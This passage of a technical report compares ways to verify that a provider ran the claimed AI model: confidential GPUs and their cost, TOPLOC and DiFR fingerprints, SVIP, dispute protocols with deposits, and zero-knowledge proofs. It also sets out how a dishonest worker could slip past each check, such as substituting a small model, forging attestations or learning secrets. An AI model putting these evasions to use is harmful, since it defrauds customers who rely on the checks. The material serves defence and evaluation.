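Chrapek and colleagues, with support from Intel, ran the only other test by university researchers. They compared a confidential and an ordinary H100 machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, made the same comparison in Google's cloud for Mozilla. The other tests in the table come from companies that sell confidential computing, including every test with more than one GPU.

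| Test | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B | More requests than it could handle | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | More requests than it could handle | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
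| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 simultaneous requests | 21.5% |
| Confidential AI | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 simultaneous requests | 1.5% |
| Confidential AI | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 simultaneous requests | 2.8–3.6% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 | 1 request | About half |
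| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 | 32 simultaneous requests | 30% |

Much of the difference between these results comes from the serving software. The Kimi results are for standard vLLM. Verma and Drean found that the delay between tokens rose by as little as 1% with TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA has adapted to confidential mode. NVIDIA and Confidential AI got their low figures with patched versions of SGLang.

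Changing one setting can sometimes recover much of the throughput lost in confidential mode. By default, vLLM tries to overlap copies with the next step, which lowers throughput when the copies can't overlap. When Yin and Wang turned this off for Qwen3.6-27B, throughput in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The same GPU reached 4,522 without confidential mode, so the loss fell from 21.5% to 9.2%.

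Yin and Wang also disagree with Confidential AI about the cause of the delay. They rule out the overhead of sending commands and trace nearly all of the delay to 1,138 small copies, each about 1.36 milliseconds slower than normal. The two teams tested different models under different loads, so both may be right, and crossing the link less often helps in both cases.

The load matters too. At 1.19 requests per second the B300 had time to spare, so the 1.1% loss says little about its capacity. Wang and colleagues went to the other extreme and sent ten requests per second to a server that could finish about one and a half. Their average wait for a first token, which rose from 280 to 341 seconds, was therefore mostly time in the queue. But their throughput figures suit a cost calculation, because the server was always busy. (They report the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the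 confidential figure instead of the ordinary one.)

The loss also depends on the length of the answers. Confidential AI's MiniMax figures in the table are for answers of 2,048 tokens. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14%. An agent that reads a long message and replies with a short tool call is closer to the 256-token case.

A faster GPU loses a larger share of its performance, because the encrypted link is hardly any faster. Yin and Wang report that the same workload lost 26% on a B300 and about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU.

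A supplier that uses adapted software can probably expect to lose a few per cent of performance, while one that installs standard vLLM on a new GPU may lose perhaps 10% to 30%. The low figures for large models would be more convincing if someone without a product to sell repeated the tests.

### From lost throughput to a price

If a machine costs $p$ dollars an hour and generates $T$ tokens per second, a million tokens cost

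$$C=\frac{10^6\,p}{3600\,T}.$$

If confidential mode reduces throughput by a share $L$ and raises the hourly price by a share $s$, the cost becomes

$$C'=C\cdot\frac{1+s}{1-L}.$$

Wang and colleagues used Google's a3-highgpu-1g machine, which has one H100. The price-comparison site CloudOptimo lists it at $8,076.41 a month, or $11.06 an hour. Running it as a confidential VM adds $0.98 an hour for the GPU and about $0.12 for the processor cores and memory, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*, for a total of about $12.16 an hour.

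| Mistral 7B on one H100 | Ordinary | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $11.06 | $12.16 |
| Tokens per second | 1,458.65 | 1,239.26 |
| Tokens per hour | 5.25 million | 4.46 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $2.11 | $2.73 |

The extra cost is 62 cents per million tokens, or 29%. The lost throughput accounts for 37 cents and Google's surcharge for the other 25. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same calculation gives an extra $1.03, or 33%.

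Azure is cheaper. CloudPrice lists both Azure's confidential H100 machine (*Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*) and the ordinary version (*Standard NC40ads H100 v5*) at $6.98 an hour in the East US 2 region. At equal prices, the 4.4% to 7.5% throughput loss that Chrapek and colleagues measured on these two machine types would raise the cost per token by 4.6% to 8.1%. In two other regions, the confidential machine costs $7.89 an hour.

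These amounts are trivial for the purchasing agent's negotiation. Even at Google's prices, attestation would add about a cent if the supplier's agent generated 10,000 tokens.

But the calculation assumes that the machine is always busy. Google's machine costs almost $8,900 a month even when idle. If the supplier's agent kept it busy 1% of the time, a million tokens would cost $273. For a supplier that now pays another company by the token, switching to a monthly charge would matter far more than the 29%.

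A small model could run on a CPU instead of a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that with few simultaneous requests and short prompts, Llama 2 7B cost up to twice as much per token on a confidential H100 as on an Intel CPU with TDX. The CPU lost this advantage at a batch size of 128 requests, and at smaller batch sizes when prompts were longer.

### Costs that the benchmarks leave out

Confidential mode makes a slow server harder to diagnose. To prevent leaks of secrets, it disables NVIDIA's tools for tracing GPU activity, and its timers can return negative values. Serving software uses those timers to choose the fastest version of each operation, so it may pick a slower one. Confidential AI had to restart the machine between tests because an early run on a GPU left in a bad state showed a 16% loss for a workload that actually loses 2%. To time individual commands, the team had to switch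 the GPU to debug mode, and a careful customer would refuse to send data to a GPU in that mode.

Every software update also needs a new reference value. Someone has to build the new version, publish its measurement, and give customers time to accept it, and none of the benchmarks measures this work. Most of the speed gains described above come from patches to the serving software, so a supplier may have to choose between a slow version that customers already accept and a fast one they don't accept yet.

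### Where a supplier can get it

A supplier can build its own service on the Google and Azure machines, or buy one from a company such as Cohere or Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work. A service that many customers share would avoid most of the cost of an idle GPU.

The large clouds' published offers are limited. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* announced confidential H100s in three zones, only on the machine type with one GPU. Google's price list for confidential GPUs includes no Blackwell models. Microsoft offers a single size, with one 94-gigabyte GPU, and CloudPrice lists it in four regions. A model with 229 billion parameters wouldn't fit on any of these machines, since it needs more than 94 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight.

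Newer servers can give one customer a confidential group of two, four or eight GPUs, but Yin and Wang point out that the customer can't attest the host software that sets up the connections between the GPUs. A supplier with a large model may also have to use its own server or a smaller hosting company, where the physical attacks described in the previous section are easier to carry out.

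## Checking inference on other people's machines: TOPLOC and later methods

Attestation is least reliable when the supplier owns the server. A checker can also test an answer by repeating the computation on a machine they trust. Repeating all of it would at least double the total computation, so researchers have looked for checks that take far less work than the original.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, needed such a check in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The model learned by attempting maths and coding problems many times and received a reward for each correct answer. Generating these attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training itself, and the company left that work to strangers using their own GPUs. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how trusted validators checked the submissions before the training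 program used them.

| How a worker might cheat | What the validators checked |
|---|---|
| Run a different or altered model | Whether a fingerprint of the computation, made with a method called TOPLOC, matched their own |
| Let a small model write and use the right one only for the fingerprint | How likely the right model found the chosen tokens |
| Stop early to save work | Whether the answer reached the maximum length or ended where the model gave stopping a probability above 10% |
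| Pick easy problems | Whether the problems matched a seed computed from the worker's address, the training step and its number of submissions |
| Report impossible scores | Whether the scores were within the permitted range |

The last check looks weak because workers also ran the model's code and reported the rewards. A worker could have marked a failed attempt as a success while staying within the permitted range, and the validators would have had to recompute the rewards to notice.

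### Why exact comparison fails

Machines that run the same job correctly often get different results, so the simplest check, rerunning the job and requiring an exact match, is unreliable. The results differ because computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Subtracting 100 afterwards leaves 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

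A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling. The order affects the result because the GPU rounds as it adds, and the common 16-bit format bf16 keeps only two or three significant digits. Most of the differences are tiny, but one can change which token the model picks, and then the rest of the answer changes too. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

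### TOPLOC step by step

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, therefore compare the model's internal values and allow some tolerance:

1. For every token, the model's last hidden layer produces a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Every 32 tokens, the worker's software selects the 128 largest and notes their positions.
2. It encodes the positions and values as a polynomial and sends the coefficients with the answer.
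3. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. It already has every token, so it can process them all in parallel instead of generating them one at a time.
4. It finds its own 128 largest activations, evaluates the polynomial at their positions, and compares the results with its own values.

The polynomial saves space. If the value at position 3 is 20 and the value at position 7 is 60, the line $y=10x-10$ passes through both points, and its two coefficients replace four numbers. In the same way, 128 coefficients replace 128 positions and 128 values. TOPLOC works with remainders, which avoids rounding. The proof takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the activations. If the checker looks up a position that the worker didn't include, the polynomial returns a meaningless number, which will usually count as a mismatch.

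Computers store these values in a kind of scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. For 16-bit models, the checker rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the proof if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match.

Large activations work best because rounding affects them less. Late in a long answer, 99.5% of exponents matched among the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096.

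| What the worker ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on various GPUs and software | At most 28 |
| A prompt with an added instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A prompt with an added instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| A prompt with an added instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

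A 32-bit checker also caught every worker that had used 16-bit precision. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. They chose the thresholds after seeing how much honest machines differed, so some success on those machines is unsurprising, but the gap between 28 and 67 leaves a good margin.

Lower precision is harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was small, and Ong and colleagues think a checker may need the same hardware and software as the worker to tell them apart. Jaghouar and colleagues say that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models, but *DiFR* says that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect them. It seems safer not to rely on TOPLOC to detect 8-bit copies, which tests from outside also mostly miss.

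For Llama 2 13B, checking took 81 milliseconds, and preparing the proof took the worker 0.26 milliseconds per token. In the INTELLECT-2 run, the proofs reduced workers' throughput by about 1%. Validators checked a random selection of submissions and usually finished within a minute.

The main loophole is that the activations show only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A worker could generate the answer with a small model and then run the large one over it once. *DiFR* argues that having to run the right model at all removes the savings that motivate cheating. But it also says that a parallel pass is often three to five times as fast as generation, so some of the savings would remain. INTELLECT-2 addresses this by checking token probabilities, because text from a small model contains more tokens to which the large model assigns very low probability.

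### Checking the random choices

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, closes the loophole by checking how the model chose each token. The random numbers behind these choices come from a seed, and a checker with the same seed gets the same numbers. Many serving programs add random noise to each token's score and pick the highest total:

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
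| "accept" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "decline" | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

With this seed, an honest worker answers "decline". If the worker sends "accept", the checker records a gap of 0.3. Rounding can change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, and over 98% of tokens matched in the experiments. The worker needs to send only the answer.

One mismatch proves little, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens. It could identify 4-bit models almost perfectly from 300 tokens. For an 8-bit cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, it needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

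Results can also differ between legitimate serving programs. With the same weights, Qwen3-30B-A3B's results differed between two serving programs about as much as they did with an 8-bit cache. The study's main baseline excludes one of these programs. According to the study, users must decide which differences they accept.

The provider also has to accept a seed and disclose how it samples tokens. A customer can avoid these requirements by requesting answers generated without randomness, but then a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for those requests.

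### A secret test

TOPLOC and Token-DiFR both require the checker to run the full model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that a customer can run without it. A platform that has the model trains several small networks on the model's hidden states, the internal values that TOPLOC also fingerprints. The customer receives a secret, and the worker receives only an encoded version of it. For each prompt, the worker feeds the hidden states and the encoded secret into one of the small networks and returns about 4 kilobytes of output. The customer computes a result from this output and an expected result from the prompt and the secret, and accepts the worker if the two results are close enough.

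In a version without the secret, a worker could skip the model and search directly for numbers that passed the check, which succeeded 99.9% of the time.

With the secret, honest workers failed 3.0% to 4.4% of the checks, and workers running a smaller model passed less than 3% of them. Sun and colleagues calculate that combining 30 prompts brings both error rates below one in 100,000. Each check takes less than a hundredth of a second.

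A worker can learn to imitate the right output after several hundred prompts under one secret, so the platform has to change secrets often. Workers can also pose as customers to collect secrets and learn to decode new ones. Sun and colleagues suggest retraining the networks after 200,000 secrets, which seems late, because by then an attacker could recover 12% to 40% of new secrets, depending on the model.

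The experiments replaced models of 13 to 70 billion parameters with models of at most 7 billion, so they don't show whether SVIP detects quantization. The test also uses the hidden states for the prompt, not the answer, so a worker could apparently process the prompt with the right model and write the answer with one that needs less compute.

### Settling disputes

The company Gensyn removes the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a library called RepOps that always adds numbers in the same order. It calculates many sums in parallel but does the additions within each sum one after another. Different GPUs then produce identical results, but Llama 3.1 8B took about twice as long to run. RepOps supported only 32-bit precision and one GPU at a time.

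If results are exactly reproducible, a customer can give the same job to two workers and accept the answer if they agree. If they don't, a referee finds the first point where they differ. In a dispute over a training job of 8,000 steps, for example, each worker sends hashes of its state at 20 points, and the first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The workers rerun those steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps, and another round narrows it to one. Each worker reruns 420 steps in total, about 5% of the job. They then compare hashes for the individual operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and the referee recomputes only the first operation whose hashes differ.

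The same procedure works for inference. One honest worker is enough to expose a false result, but if both workers cheat in the same way, the customer accepts a wrong answer. Running Llama 3.1 8B twice at half speed also takes about four times as much machine time as running it normally.

Other systems recompute a job only if someone objects. In *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), each request specifies the software, the GPU type and the random seed, so that rerunning it with those settings gives exactly the same answer. The operator publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer, and anyone can challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, a committee reruns the job and votes on whether the answers match. If they don't, the operator loses its deposit. The system assumes that at least two-thirds of the verifiers, weighted by their deposits, are honest.

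*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) also waits for a challenge and narrows the dispute to one operation, but it sets a separate limit on rounding error for each operation. This works on different GPUs without a special library, and added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B at 32-bit precision. With limits based on worst-case rounding theory, up to 2.4% of attacks on that model succeeded. None succeeded with much tighter limits based on measurements from real GPUs, but applying those limits requires a committee with an honest majority.

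### How large a deposit has to be

Checking a random share of jobs is cheap, but it lets some cheating through, so the penalty has to make up for the missed cases. Suppose a worker leaves a deposit $D$ and saves $s$ by cheating on a job. The checker examines a share $q$ of all jobs, and a worker who gets caught loses the deposit and gains nothing from that job. The expected profit from cheating is

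$$(1-q)s-qD,$$

so cheating doesn't pay when $qD>(1-q)s$. If a smaller model saves one cent per job, the deposit has to exceed these amounts:

| Share of jobs checked | Deposit |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0.09 |
| 1% | $0.99 |
| 0.1% | $9.99 |

Cheating on every job doesn't help the worker. With 1% of jobs checked, it would get away with 99 on average before getting caught, and save 99 cents. This holds only if the network keeps the deposit until the checks are finished and the worker doesn't know in advance which jobs the checker will pick.

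If a check catches only some of the cheating, the effective value of $q$ is lower. A check that misses half the cases doubles the required deposit to about $1.99 when 1% of jobs are checked. At that rate, with SVIP's 3.13% false alarm rate for Llama 3.1 70B, an honest worker would fail a check about once every 3,200 jobs, so a network shouldn't take a deposit after a single failure.

INTELLECT-2's network penalised and expelled workers whose submissions failed. Expulsion alone would be a weak deterrent in a network that anyone can join, because an expelled worker could return under a new name.

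In EigenAI and TAO, $q$ depends on how often someone recomputes a result. If everyone has been honest for months, observers have little reason to keep spending compute on checks, and cheating becomes more attractive.

The deposit also has to cover whatever the worker could gain by cheating, which may be far more than the cost of computation. If the supplier in the earlier example could earn an extra $10,000 from the purchasing agent with a dishonest answer, a 1% chance of a check would require a deposit of more than $990,000. Checking every answer makes more sense for a negotiation like that.

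### Who can do the checking

If the supplier uses an open model, the purchasing agent could rent a GPU and check the answers itself. It would need the supplier's complete prompt, including the system prompt, which the supplier may want to keep secret. Even then, a match would show which model wrote the text but not whether the safety filter ran.

Only the owner of a closed model and parties the owner trusts have its weights. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer also lacks the hidden parts of the prompt and the random seed. SVIP doesn't require the customer to have the weights, but whoever trains its networks still needs them. The owner of a closed model could use these methods to check a reseller or its own servers, but outsiders need a checker that both they and the owner trust.

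That checker could be a program in a TEE. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses a 32-bit computation in an Intel TDX enclave as its reference and tests whether it can detect 8-bit models and smaller substitutes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recomputes blocks of training or inference in a TEE and accepts small rounding differences. With both methods, the result again depends on the chip maker. *TensorCommitments* (2026) tries to avoid rerunning the model. The provider commits to the model's weights and hidden states, and a customer can then audit the run with a few short proofs.

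Attesting the workers themselves would be harder. In an open network, the worker owns the machine and could carry out the physical attacks described earlier without interruption. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs, and received the secret seed it shares with trusted machines. They recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary participants as trusted nodes. In addition, many of INTELLECT-2's workers could use consumer GPUs, most of which lack a confidential mode.

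A stolen chip key doesn't help a worker pass TOPLOC or Token-DiFR, because the checker compares the computation itself, but the key can still expose private data. EigenAI gives the decryption key for a disputed request only to attested TEEs, so a verifier that used a stolen chip key to forge its attestation could read the customer's prompt and still vote honestly on the answer.

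## Zero-knowledge proofs that a given model gave an answer

Unlike most of the checks described so far, a zero-knowledge proof of inference requires neither a copy of the model's weights nor a chip that the checker trusts. The provider publishes a commitment once, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, and then sends a proof with each answer. Anyone can use an ordinary computer to check that the committed weights produced the answer. The proof is called "zero-knowledge" because checking it reveals nothing else about the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that does this for a model with 400 billion parameters.

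### Checking one matrix product

These proofs work with whole numbers, so the provider first scales and rounds the model's decimals. In a toy layer, the weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 become 2, 7, 1 and 4. The layer multiplies the input $X$ by the weights $W$:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&7\\1&4\end{pmatrix},\quad XW=Y=\begin{pmatrix}7&25\\13&48\end{pmatrix}$$

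The customer knows $X$ and $Y$, but has only a commitment to $W$. The check, called sumcheck, uses a random number $r$ to combine pairs of numbers $(a,b)$ into $(1-r)a+rb$.

1. The customer picks 3 for the rows and 4 for the columns. Mixing the rows of $Y$ gives (25, 94), and mixing those two numbers gives 301.
2. Mixing the rows of $X$ gives (6, 13), and mixing the columns of $W$ gives (22, 13). If $Y$ is right, 6 × 22 + 13 × 13 must also be 301. It is, but the customer can't see the second pair.
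3. The provider therefore sends the formula $g(k)=(6+7k)(22-9k)$, multiplied out as $132+100k-63k^2$. The customer checks that $g(0)+g(1)=132+169=301$.
4. The customer picks another random number, 2, and gets $g(2)=80$. Mixing its own pair (6, 13) gives 20, so the hidden pair must mix to 4.
5. The provider proves that the committed weights do mix to 4.

If the provider used cheaper weights and got 47 instead of 48, step 1 would give 289, and the provider would have to send a different formula. For example, $126+100k-63k^2$ passes step 3 but gives 74 in step 4, where the true weights give 80. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two points, and a real system picks its random numbers from a very large range.

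In a large model, the customer doesn't see what passes between the layers. Checking one layer's output ends in a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output, so the proof works backwards from the answer to the prompt. The provider and customer don't need to exchange messages, because the provider gets each "random" number by hashing everything in the proof so far. This prevents the provider from choosing convenient numbers and lets anyone check the proof later.

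Step 5 needs a special kind of commitment, because with an ordinary hash, the provider would have to reveal the whole file. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that first stretches the weights to twice their length with an error-correcting code, so that changing a single weight changes more than half of the stretched list. The commitment is the root of a hash tree over this list. To prove the mixed value, the provider repeatedly folds the list in half with random numbers until one number remains, and the customer checks the folding at 153 random places.

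The toy version isn't yet zero-knowledge, since dividing 132 by 6 reveals the hidden 22. A zero-knowledge system adds random masks to such messages.

Real systems also keep only remainders after dividing by a large prime, which can hide an error because different numbers can leave the same remainder. With the prime 97, for example, 145 and 48 both leave 48. Sable therefore limits the size of every number so that the sums in its layers stay below its prime of about 2.1 billion.

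### Looking up the nonlinear steps

Some steps in a model aren't sums of products, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities. The provider replaces them with public tables of inputs and rounded outputs, and proves that every pair it used is in the table. This toy table contains $e^{-x}$ multiplied by ten:

| Input | Output | Input + 2 × output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
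| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the model looks up 1, then 0, then 1 again. The provider commits to the pairs it used and to how often it used each row. Only then does the customer pick two random numbers. The first, 2, combines each pair into one number, as in the last column. The second, 31, goes into a sum of fractions, with one fraction per lookup on the left and one per row on the right:

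$$\frac{1}{31-9}+\frac{1}{31-20}+\frac{1}{31-9}=\frac{2}{31-9}+\frac{1}{31-20}=\frac{40}{220}$$

If the provider had used a false output of 5 for one of the 1s, that pair would combine to 11, and the left side would be 41/220. The provider couldn't adjust the counts to match, because it had committed to them before it knew the random numbers.

Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B contains about 108 billion lookups. That is too many for one sum, because repeated false pairs could cancel out. For example, with the prime 97, 97 copies of the same false pair would add up to a fraction with a numerator of 97, which counts as zero. Sable avoids this by splitting the lookups into groups smaller than its prime.

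### How far the cost has fallen

zkLLM, a system from 2024, proved models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that for a model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a 183-kilobyte proof.

Much of the work since then has used GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In 2025, zkGPT generated a proof for GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a 16-core CPU. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), using different software, took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on 32 CPU threads. FlashProve and Sable, both from November 2026, handle far larger models.

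| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 13B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B (about 16B used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| GPU | A100 | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Tokens | 2,048 | 24 requests of 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Proving time | 803 s | 223 s | 92.5 s |
| Seconds per billion parameters used and 1,000 tokens | 30.2 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Proof size | 183 kB (7B model) | 18.8 MB per request | 141 MB |
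| Time to check | 2.4 s (7B model) | 17 s | 19 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

By this measure, FlashProve is 54 times more efficient than zkLLM, though part of the difference comes from faster GPUs. The improvement is larger for Maverick. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve needs about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it proves 24 requests together. Proving a single request is less efficient, at 17 tokens per second according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), so a full request takes about a minute.

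Proofs have grown because the newer systems build their commitments from hashes instead of the kind of cryptography that kept zkLLM's proofs short. Anthropic says the hashes should withstand quantum computers.

Proving still takes far more computation than inference. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own serving software, but about 90 times as long as a faster 8-bit server. By comparison, a confidential GPU usually loses between a few per cent and 30% of its speed.

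Sable is also unsuitable when the weights must stay secret. Each proof reveals a few numbers from the stretched list, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. FlashProve avoids this, but each of its commitments lasts only about 16 million requests, and making a new one takes 39 minutes.

Methods that need less computation prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the customer checks a single path of neurons through the network. The provider can commit to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but the proof reveals the weights along the path, and the check would miss an error elsewhere.

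### The integer version of the model

The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, which sometimes gives different answers from the version that providers normally serve. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

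A provider that wants to prove its answers exactly therefore has to serve the integer version, which is slower even without proofs. For a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and a 16-token answer, Solberg's software took 1.86 seconds, while the 8-bit server took about 1.1.

Song tries to avoid the switch by leaving the ordinary server unchanged and proving that random samples of its computation are within normal rounding error. The commitment covers the hidden prompt and the sampling rule as well as the weights. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and always pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as much proving work. The prototype already needs 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in a less strict mode. Song also hasn't yet shown that this version of the prover keeps everything secret.

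### Sampling, and the name of the model

A provider that controlled the model's random choices could generate a hundred answers and send the one it liked best. To prevent this, Sable derives the random seed from the customer's nonce, the prompt, the settings and the commitment. Its proof also covers the rule for when an answer ends, because otherwise a provider could cut an answer short and still produce a valid proof. A provider could, however, refuse to answer until a new nonce gave a seed it liked, so Solberg suggests customers count refusals.

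FlashProve doesn't check sampling. Solberg, whose system competes with it, says that by default each proof confirms one token, the model's most likely next one. Confirming a 200-token reply this way would take 200 proofs, or about half an hour on one H100. An optional setting checks a whole reply against a looser standard.

Even a perfect proof identifies the weights only by their commitment. The supplier in the earlier example could commit to a small model, call it version 3 of the well-known one, and send a valid proof with every offer. Solberg proposes a registry that publishes the right commitment when a model comes out. Anyone can recompute an open model's commitment from the public files, but customers have to trust the developer of a closed model, as they would with a published hash of secret weights. The registry also has to specify the lookup tables, since a supplier that provided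 its own could change what the model computes.

The customer also relies on the checking program being correct. Anthropic's team wrote FlashProve's security proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but according to Pogorelec the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. One of the two checking programs is written in Lean, and it agreed with the faster one on every test proof. The program that makes the zero-knowledge proofs hasn't been formally checked. An error in that program shouldn't get a false claim past a sound checker, but it could leak the model's weights.

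### When a slow proof is enough

Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan, and the applicant suspects that the bank used a cheaper model than the approved one. The bank can prove months later that the approved model gave the answer if it kept the prompt, the nonce and the weights. At Sable's speed, proving a decision of 4,096 tokens takes a minute and a half and costs 6.4 cents. The bank must also have published its commitment beforehand and signed the answer when it gave it. The applicant also needs a rule that a missing proof counts against the bank.

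If applicants dispute one decision in a thousand, the proofs add about 5% to the cost of running the model. The integer version probably adds more, because the bank can't predict which decisions applicants will dispute and so has to use it for all of them. The bank would also need a proof system that hides the model's weights. FlashProve hides them, but it accepts only 1,024 tokens per request, which may be too few for a loan application.

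Zero-knowledge proofs also work well for test results, because nobody has to wait for them during a conversation. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed combining proofs of a model's outputs on a test into one attestation that customers can check. With Sable, proving 500 answers of 4,096 tokens in groups of four would take just under nine hours on one GPU and cost about $22. As with tests in a TEE, a customer could then connect a later answer to the score, even for a closed model.

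Proving every step of an agent's work is harder. If the supplier's agent made 20 calls of 16,384 tokens each to an open model, Sable's proofs would cost $5.60 and take more than two hours on one GPU. The price is small for a large order, but the wait would hold up a live negotiation. As with recomputation, the purchasing agent would also need the supplier's full prompts, and the proofs wouldn't cover the safety filter.
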